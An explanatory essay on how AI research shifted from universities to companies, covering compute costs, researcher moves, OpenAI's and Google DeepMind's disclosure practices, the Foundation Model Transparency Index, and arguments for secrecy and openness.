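Genetically engineered mice provide evidence about the kind of research that restrictions discourage. In the 1980s and early 1990s, scientists developed several ways to alter mouse genes to study human diseases. Knock-out mice lack a particular gene. Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, and the Cre-lox method switches genes off in chosen tissues.

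All three technologies were patented. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, and researchers could buy the animals for roughly what it cost to supply them. DuPont controlled the patents on the other two, including the oncomouse, which a Harvard professor had developed with some of the company's money. DuPont required a licence and annual reports on experiments, limited the sharing of mice between laboratories, and claimed a share of revenue from any product that came out of the research. A laboratory could try to make its own mouse, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent.

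After years of complaints from scientists, the NIH negotiated agreements with DuPont in 1998 for Cre-lox mice and in 1999 for oncomice. Academics then needed only a one-page form and a small fee, and DuPont dropped its claim to a share of their later products. It could still charge for commercial use, according to the NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared research before and after the agreements. Scientists normally describe a new mouse in a paper that later users cite, so the study used citations to follow more than 2,000 types of mice. The agreements covered about a tenth of these types. Knock-out mice and mice with natural mutations were the comparison group, because access to them had not changed.

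Citations to the DuPont mice increased relative to the others, by 20–40% according to Williams's account of an earlier draft. Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited that mouse before. Papers about the newly accessible mice appeared in a wider range of journals and contained more keywords that nobody had connected with those mice. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) suggests this happened because a laboratory that already uses a mouse will keep using it for similar work, but an outsider with an untested idea will hesitate to pay a high price for an experiment that may fail.

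The type of research that grew depended on what the old rules had blocked. Researchers could already get Oncomice informally, but using them for applied work carried a legal risk. After the agreement, citations in applied journals increased. Cre-lox mice had been much harder to get, and their new citations came mainly from basic research.

These results support Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein's argument that academic freedom opens up new lines of research. Aghion and Dewatripont also co-wrote the mouse study, so it is not an independent test, but the comparison with knock-out mice makes it fairly strong evidence.

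Easier access could also have discouraged scientists from creating new mice, since they could earn less from them. In the published version, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no such decline. This is weak evidence about companies, because academics have reasons besides money to do research and DuPont kept its commercial rights.

### Why AI models are a harder case

These estimates may not apply to AI companies, which now keep many of their training methods secret. Celera's control was temporary, and everyone knew roughly when it would end. The genome has essentially one correct sequence, so the public project could reproduce Celera's results and release them. Training an AI model has no single correct result, so a public laboratory might build an equally good model by another method without ever learning how a company built its own. No law generally requires the company to reveal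 its method later.

Permanent secrecy could therefore slow research more than Celera's contracts did. If one year of restrictions left research on a gene a year behind, keeping a method secret could hold researchers back until someone else discovers it. But others may rediscover it quickly in a field where many companies work on similar problems and employees move between them.

The loss also depends on what outsiders want to do. Celera's customers needed the sequence itself, but a biologist can use an AI model without knowing how the company trained it. For that biologist, a closed model is more like one of DuPont's mice. Price and conditions of use matter most, and low prices and few conditions could bring in many newcomers, as they did in mouse genetics. Someone who wants to study or improve the model itself may need its trained parameters or details of its training, which cheap access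 does not provide.

The damage from keeping a training method secret would also be harder to measure. Williams had a list of the genes that Celera controlled and the year each became public. If a company never discloses a training method, outsiders may not know it exists, and economists have no release date from which to measure what changed.

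## AI research moves from universities to companies

Almost all leading AI models are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called parameters. Universities developed much of deep learning, the method behind these models, during decades when it yielded few products to sell, and governments funded a good deal of the work. Companies entered the field after 2012, and by 2021 they were building nearly all of the largest models. Universities soon lacked the money to build models as large as those of Google or OpenAI, whereas the public genome project had been able to match Celera.

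### Decades without a product

In the late 1950s the US Navy paid for the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed. The Navy also helped fund the work of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who published an influential account of backpropagation in 1986. Most neural networks still learn by this method, which measures the error in a network's output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed, and changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error.

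Neural networks were out of fashion for much of the 1990s and 2000s. Hinton was by then at the University of Toronto, where he relied on Canadian research grants. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian institute funded by governments and donors, started a program under Hinton that connected the few groups still working on the subject, including Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Yann LeCun's in New York. A company would have had little reason to pay for this, since nobody knew when the work would become useful or who would profit from it.

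Companies also contributed. LeCun developed the convolutional network, a design suited to images, at Bell Labs around 1990, and banks later used it to read handwritten cheques.

The networks also needed data. Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton and later Stanford, whose funders included the National Science Foundation, released ImageNet in 2009. The group had collected millions of photographs from the internet and paid people on an Amazon marketplace to label them. In the yearly competition that followed, programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories.

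In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a network now called AlexNet. Its top five guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The team trained AlexNet in about six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

Google bought the three researchers' new company within months, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to run an AI laboratory. Public money had funded the field during its unprofitable years, and companies hired its leading researchers once its methods worked. This is a large spillover, as one would expect from the case for public funding.

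### The transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier networks usually processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step could not begin until the previous one had finished. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

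For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to get a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values. In "the bank raised its rates", "rates" could get a high weight when the network interprets "bank".

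This operation is called attention, and it came partly from public research. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio, working mainly at the University of Montreal, had added a form of it to a translation network in 2014. The Google team showed that a network could work without reading word by word.

OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer in 2018, and Google put its own transformer, BERT, into its search engine in 2019. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* uses this history to argue that basic and applied research overlap in AI. Companies put this product of basic research to use almost immediately, so the work is unlikely to split into basic research at universities and commercialization at companies.

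The transformer is a doubtful example of basic research in the strict sense, because the team was trying to improve translation. But it supports the argument that basic and applied research overlap, since work on one practical problem produced a design that suited almost any kind of text, and later images and proteins.

Drug development is easier to divide between universities and companies than AI research is. A university can identify a target for a new drug at a reasonable cost, and a company can then pay for clinical trials. In *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood quotes Neil Thompson of MIT as saying of AI that "you can't break it apart in an easy way". A new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which OpenAI owns.

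### Measuring the shift

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Thompson measured how far research had moved in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, which the journal Science published in 2023. Brookings gives their main results:

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best results on 20 benchmarks | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
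| Papers at ten leading conferences | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| New AI PhDs | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. The figures for benchmarks and papers include work that companies did jointly with universities, so they overstate what companies did alone. Companies took over nearly all the building of large models, but 62% of the conference papers in 2020 had no company author.

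In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 influential models. They classed a model as large-scale if the compute (processing power) used to train it was in the top quarter for models of its time. University laboratories built about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers have dominated since 2017, and they built 81% of the large-scale models in 2022.

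The most recent full-year count is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025, or 92%. Universities built one on their own and another five with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42 of the 95.

### What makes a model notable

These counts come from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of several thousand models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

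- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- It cost more than $1 million to train, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was the best in the world at some recognized task.
- It is historically significant, or Epoch's staff judge it equally important.

The conditions on cost and users favor companies. *70 Years of AI*, a personal project by Malik that uses Epoch's data, puts the highest training cost up to 2025 at $388 million. By that figure, a model would qualify on cost only if training it cost about $3.9 million or more, which few university projects could afford. The threshold also rises whenever a company sets a new record for training cost.

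A university's model can qualify for the database most easily through citations, but these take years to build up, so it might qualify only three years after its release. A company's model can qualify on the day of its release because it was expensive. Recent years will therefore look more dominated by companies than they will in a later edition of the database. The citation threshold is 5,000 in the database's documentation but 1,000 in Epoch AI's *AI Models*.

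This lag may help explain why industry's share of notable models jumps from 60% for 2023 to nearly 90% for 2024 in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The actual share probably didn't change that much in one year.

Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as a collaboration only if universities and companies each supplied at least 30% of the authors. If a company's paper has ten authors and two of them are professors, the model counts as the company's alone.

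Even if ten university models from 2025 eventually qualify instead of one, companies will still have built 84% of the total. But the count measures who builds prominent models, which is a narrower question than who does AI research.

### Compute, data and pay

The compute used to train leading models doubled about every six months from the early 2010s, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubles only about every two years, so developers had to buy many more chips and run them for longer.

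Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Renting the chips to repeat a run of that size would cost roughly $170 million. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The run would then take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds on one chip, or 69 million hours. The estimate assumes a rental price of $2.50 an hour, which is plausible for 2026, though rates vary a great deal.

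| Model | Builder | Operations | Time on one H100 | Cost to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | University of Toronto | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 20 minutes | under $1 |
| Larger transformer (2017) | Google | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 16 hours | $40 |
| Model at Grok-3's threshold (2025) | xAI | 10²⁶ | 7,900 years | $174 million |

A university group with $500,000 a year for computing, a generous budget for most, could keep 23 chips running all year and would need about 350 years to finish the Grok-3 training run. At half the rental price, it would still need more than 170 years. These estimates leave out salaries and all the experiments that come before the final run, and the newest models have probably used more compute than Grok-3.

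The middle row of the table is the most surprising, because a university could easily have paid for the final experiments in the transformer paper. They used eight chips for three and a half days and a public collection of translated sentences. Google's advantage in 2017 was probably its large group of skilled people, who could try many ideas quickly. Compute became decisive later, when researchers found that the same design kept improving as they made it bigger.

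Governments could also afford a frontier training run. US federal agencies other than the Department of Defense set aside about $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021, enough for eight runs at this price. Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019. But the agencies divide their money among many projects, while a company can spend such a sum on one model.

Training a model on thousands of chips takes engineers as well as money. The engineers have to divide the model among the chips and fix the hardware when it fails, but university AI research is often done by one doctoral student or a small team. Several of the leading AI companies rent out computing power, or have a partner that does, so they get it cheaply and have access to experts in running it.

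Companies also have more data, though this advantage is easy to exaggerate. Brookings mentions the 100 billion messages that WhatsApp's users sent each day in 2020, but these are encrypted and the company cannot read them. Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public internet, which universities can also collect. However, universities have no equivalent of the conversations that millions of people have with a commercial chatbot, from which a company can learn where its model fails.

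Pay is the third reason for the move. Companies offer AI graduates very large pay packages because their skills can raise revenue, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). In most fields, a university can partly make up for lower pay with freedom, as in the theory of Aghion and colleagues.

In AI, that freedom may be worth little or nothing. Researchers who want to study the largest models can often do so only inside a company, so the better-paid job also offers the more interesting work. Universities keep their advantage mainly for people whose questions need little compute or have no commercial value.

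### Where researchers go

Among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, academia or government, the share who chose industry peaked at 77% in 2022, according to Stanford HAI. By 2024 it had fallen to 65%.

| New AI PhDs hired by | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |

The share of new PhDs hired by companies fell between 2022 and 2024, which Stanford HAI says challenges the idea of a brain drain. The number companies hired rose slightly, though. Their share fell because there were more graduates, and 66 of the 80 additional graduates went to academia. The figures also leave out professors and experienced researchers who leave universities later in their careers.

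The shift away from industry may already be over. In the Computing Research Association's survey of North American computing departments, industry's share of new PhDs from American departments fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. These figures cover all of computing, so the pattern may differ for AI specialists.

Professors' departures may matter more than graduates' career choices, because professors train the next generation. According to Brookings, the number of AI faculty whom companies hired from American computer science departments grew eightfold after 2006. In *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital, and Innovation* (2022), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied departures between 2004 and 2018 and found that students at the affected universities later started fewer AI companies and raised less money for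 them.

Gofman and Jin found little sign of other problems at those universities or in their cities that could explain the effect. It was clearest when the departing professor had tenure, worked at a top university or specialized in deep learning. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that students lost a source of knowledge they would have needed to start companies. The study did not measure what the professors achieved at their new employers, so it shows the harm from their departures but not any benefits.

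In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found a growing net flow of researchers from universities to companies, especially from elite universities to firms such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers who worked on deep learning or whose papers were more influential were more likely to leave. Those who moved gained citations at first, but the gain faded the longer they stayed.

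Jurowetzki and colleagues read this decline in citations as a sign that knowledge was becoming private. That is plausible, since a researcher who cannot publish will stop collecting citations. But people may also change jobs at a high point in their careers, in which case some decline would have followed anyway. Citation counts also exclude work that goes straight into a product.

### Fewer topics

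Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos studied whether companies were changing what the field studies in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020). They analyzed the text of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication, and found that the range of topics had stopped growing in the years before 2020. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than university papers and were more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, ethics and uses such as health care.

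Whether this was harmful depends on what the neglected methods would have produced. Deep learning has succeeded far beyond what most researchers expected in 2020, so concentrating on it looks like a good decision in hindsight. But if a better method exists, there may be few people looking for it. Neural networks survived because a handful of academics kept working on them when most of the field preferred other methods.

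Besiroglu and colleagues counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from the 25 largest areas of machine learning, to see where computing power was becoming more important. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in such terms in an area was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. In language modeling the fall was 2.8%. Rising costs may have pushed academics out, but companies may also have entered these areas for commercial reasons and brought their large computers with them.

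Many academics have responded by studying models that companies give away. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 20 papers in 2019 used or examined BERT or closely related models, and by 2021 there were 65. This approach is cheap and often useful, but it lets companies decide which models academics can study.

Scientists outside AI also tend to use small, freely available models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined more than half a million papers that cited large general-purpose models. In 2015 the average model scientists used was 5.4 times larger than the average new model. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one scientists used.

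Papers that used larger models attracted more citations, about 1.2 times as many for every tenfold increase in model size. Trišović and colleagues say small models may be holding science back, but they call the evidence only suggestive. Well-funded laboratories probably use larger models and get more citations regardless of model size. Many scientists also use these models to analyze images, for which a small model may be enough.

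### Do universities and companies work together?

Collaboration could narrow the divide, since a professor with a partner at Google might get access to Google's computers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, measured how common such collaboration is. They collected about 127,000 AI papers posted on arXiv between 2021 and 2025, and used a language model to identify whether each paper's authors came from universities, companies or both.

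They then compared the share of mixed papers with the share expected if authors teamed up at random. Suppose 30% of authors work for companies and 70% for universities. A random team of five would be all-company with probability 0.3⁵ and all-university with probability 0.7⁵, so it would be mixed about 83% of the time. If 20% of real papers are mixed, the ratio of actual to expected collaboration is 0.24.

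In the study this ratio was usually between 0.23 and 0.37. Many papers did not list affiliations clearly, and correcting for these raised the range to 0.33 to 0.47. Maganur and Kejriwal suggest that the cost of computing may be keeping the two groups apart.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Researchers mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so almost any two groups of institutions would collaborate much less than random mixing would predict. The ratio was also about as low in 2021, before ChatGPT, as it was in 2025, and it should have fallen if rising costs were reducing collaboration between the groups. The study is better evidence that collaboration has failed to grow than that it has declined.

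### What universities still do

Universities still write most AI papers. They produced 68% of those published in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while government institutions produced 12% and companies 11%. The boom in language models has not reduced their share. Maganur and Kejriwal's counts, corrected for missing affiliations, imply that purely academic teams wrote 64% of the papers in both 2021 and 2025, even though the total more than tripled.

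Universities also lead among the most influential papers. Companies on their own wrote 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but only 6 of those of 2024. This count leaves out joint work, and Google contributed to 7 of the 2024 papers. Part of the drop may also reflect companies publishing less of what they find, so the drop doesn't show that universities have overtaken them.

The claim that universities lead in theory is plausible but harder to check, because none of these counts separates theory from other work. Theoretical research needs little compute, and purely academic teams have generally kept a larger share of the research in areas where computing needs grew least. Theorists also lose less by staying at a university, since they can do most of their work there.

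Universities and companies now specialize to some extent. Universities produce a wide range of ideas, theory and criticism, while companies do their own basic research and build the largest models. In drug development, by contrast, universities make early discoveries and pass them on to companies.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think universities should accept that they cannot compete at the frontier. They want universities to concentrate instead on judging the quality of research, checking whether results can be reproduced and acting as a counterweight to private interests.

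This role has its own difficulties. Thompson points out that one way to check a company's model for fairness is to build another model and compare the two, but universities lack the resources to do this. Examining the original model instead requires access, which the company controls.

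## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the move from open publication to limited disclosure

Outsiders can check a company's AI model, or build on the research behind it, only if the company shows them enough of its work. For about a decade, large technology companies shared their work fairly freely. They recruited academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. OpenAI started as a charity that promised to share its research. After it released ChatGPT in 2022, the leading companies began asking staff to keep their advances secret, and some told researchers to stop publishing.

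### From nonprofit to company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory co-chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Its research director was Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised that it would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

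In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a legal dispute with Musk. The recruitment argument fits Stern's finding that scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom to publish, which was useful to a charity competing with Google for staff.

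The original funding plan lasted just over three years. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) said that the most impressive AI systems used the most compute, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff. It therefore set up a for-profit arm that could take money from investors and was controlled by the nonprofit's board. At the rental price used earlier, the original $1 billion would pay for fewer than six training runs the size of Grok-3's.

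The new arm capped investors' returns. In the first round, the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of board members could own a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI also disclosed less about each new language model:

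- **GPT-2 (2019).** OpenAI described the model in a paper but held back the largest version for nine months, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam.
- **GPT-3 (2020).** The paper gave the model's size and the sources of its training data, but outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's own service.
- **GPT-4 (2023).** The technical report covered test results and safety work but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method.

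OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for leaving out so much about GPT-4, and Sutskever told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time. OpenAI needed investors to pay for its computers, and investors wanted products that rivals could not easily copy, so the cost of compute probably explains much of the secrecy as well as the change in structure. But it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI held back GPT-2 before it had a product to protect.

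### What the nonprofit still controls

OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

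OpenAI no longer limits investors' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now gains in proportion to its stake, like any other shareholder, and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI builds AGI and becomes as valuable as its founders hoped, the Foundation will probably receive a smaller share of the gains than it would have under the 2019 rules.

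The Foundation's formal powers are much greater than its 26% stake suggests:

- It appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.
- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

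These powers come from a special class of shares, so the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake in the company and still choose the board (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

The main weakness is that, to overrule the company, most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would have to overrule a board on which they also sit. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The chief executives of two banks joined both boards in July, as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

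Critics of the restructuring disagree about how much protection is left. The campaign group Not For Private Gain says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome is still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. It credits the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who won 20 concessions before agreeing not to object.

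The Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It had held the new shares for only two months by then. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the Foundation planned to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

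The Foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but neither its listed powers nor its spending plans restore the 2015 promise. OpenAI's description of its structure includes no commitment to publish research or share patents.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It was known for publishing its successes, such as AlphaGo, in scientific journals. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a top professional at the board game Go. In 2023, to compete with OpenAI, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, where most of the transformer's inventors had worked.

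In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before publishing and that some papers had to wait six months. The embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

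Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

A six-month delay is short compared with Celera's control of its genes, though it matters more in a field that moves as fast as AI. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports a more worrying claim by former researchers, that the laboratory had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and other work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

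Withholding unfavorable results distorts the scientific record in a way that delaying publication does not. Suppose researchers compare Google's model with a competitor's on 20 tasks, and each model wins ten. If only the papers about Google's wins appear, readers will think its model is clearly better. With a six-month delay, they would eventually see all 20 results.

Google does not seem to have loosened the rules since. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described AI companies in general as withholding research they might once have shared. In August, Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reported that the stricter rules had caused friction with researchers who joined to do open-ended science. That month Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder, handed daily control to its chief technology officer,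 Koray Kavukcuoglu.

If scientists value freedom to publish, stricter rules should make it harder to hire and keep them. Nolan gives figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff at ten companies. In 2023 Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed.

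Limits on publication were probably not the main reason people left. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which are not known for publishing everything they find. Current and former employees also mentioned large pay offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Publication may have mattered more to people who started their own companies, such as David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo.

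### Why the transparency index fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from several American universities has produced since 2023, is the most detailed measure of what AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can use to build many products.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models, giving one point for each satisfactory disclosure. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data, compute and labor. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how the company distributes it and how people use it.

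Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. This looks like a collapse, but the companies and the questions both changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentions both changes without estimating their effect. The scores of the nine companies in both editions help separate them:

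| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| **Average** | **55** | **49** |

These nine companies' scores fell by six points on average, about a third of the overall drop. The rest of the drop came from changes in which companies the index covered. Five companies that averaged about 63 in 2024 left the index, and the four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22.

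Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 and reworked the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The way the team collected information also affects the comparison between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote reports about themselves and often disclosed things they had never made public. In 2025 only seven did, and the team used an AI agent to help search public documents for information on the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by just two points, from 56 to 54.

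The 18-point fall is therefore poor evidence that companies in general became less transparent. But the averages don't show how much the companies differed. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the other seven all lost points.

The best evidence of growing secrecy is that companies have stopped disclosing facts they used to disclose. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as its compute provider, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. Neither did so in 2025. Meta published a technical report on an earlier version of Llama but not on Llama 4.

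The most open companies also have less to lose from disclosure. IBM said its model cost about $10 million and Writer said its own cost $7–8 million, far less than a frontier model. Both sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know whether a supplier trained its model on pirated books. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three or fewer of the 34 points for data, compute and other inputs.

### Startups that rarely publish

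A preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, measured publication more directly. The researchers, who included John Ioannidis of Stanford, identified 317 AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints whose first or last author worked for one of these companies, since those positions usually go to the people most responsible for a paper.

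The researchers found 2,077 publications, an average of about six or seven per company, but more than half the companies had none. The top 5% of companies, roughly 16 of them, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reprints the journalist Celina Zhao's account of the study.

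The unicorns published about 0.1% of AI papers in 2025. Companies of all kinds wrote 11% of AI papers in 2024, according to the Stanford count described earlier, so nearly all company papers must come from other companies, especially older ones such as Google and Microsoft. The two counts use different rules, but the gap is too large to be explained by that difference.

The study did not count blog posts, code or weights (a model's trained parameters). Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, thinks these matter more than journal articles. AI companies often announce results in blog posts and technical reports because peer review can take months or years. Ghosh mainly cares whether a company releases enough for others to check its work and build on it.

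This is a strong objection. A company that gives away a powerful model but writes no paper would count as contributing nothing, although researchers might use the model every day. The study is good evidence that most AI startups stay out of the scientific literature, but it provides little evidence of how much they share in other ways. Many probably do little basic research anyway, since a company can reach a $1 billion valuation by selling software that runs on someone else's model.

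### Arguments for secrecy and openness

The commercial argument for secrecy is that published research spills over to competitors, who can profit from it without having funded it. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it, because a patent stops others from selling the drug. Patents protect AI methods poorly. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anyone pays Google to use it. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer and became one of Google's main competitors.

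Google applies the same reasoning to small details. It told Wan and colleagues that competitors could combine a compute figure with a description of the model and its data to work out how Google had built it. This is plausible, since a competitor could use those numbers to decide whether to spend its money on a larger model or on more data. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason not to discuss their data, though secrecy for that reason doesn't benefit the public.

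The second argument concerns misuse. A company can block a dangerous request to its own service, or close the account of someone who keeps making them. It can't do either with a model that people have downloaded, and it can't take the model back. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, often at little cost. This is a serious reason to withhold the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but a much weaker reason to keep secret how much electricity the company used to train it.

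The main scientific argument for openness is that outsiders can catch errors and false claims. In 2015 Ioannidis was the first to publicly question the absence of peer-reviewed studies from Theranos, a blood-testing company whose technology turned out to be fraudulent. A released AI model is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can try it and see whether it works. But users can't find out why it works, or test a model that the company keeps for itself.

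Openness also lets others build on a result, as researchers did once the genes Celera had sequenced became public. In AI, companies have benefited from this as much as universities have. Google's transformer, for example, drew on published work from Montreal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because they can have different consequences. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term, as it would spread the benefits of AI more widely.

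Bostrom's main worry was a race to build very advanced AI. A company a year ahead of its nearest competitor could spend six months making its system safer and still finish first. If published research shortened its lead to two months, the same delay would put it behind. Openness about science and source code could therefore push developers to skip safety work. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals was more likely to be good in both the short and long term.

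This argument is valid, but it depends on the leader using its lead for safety. It also depends on secrecy producing a long lead, which hasn't happened so far. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, which may have slowed Google and Anthropic, but both had released comparable models about a year later.

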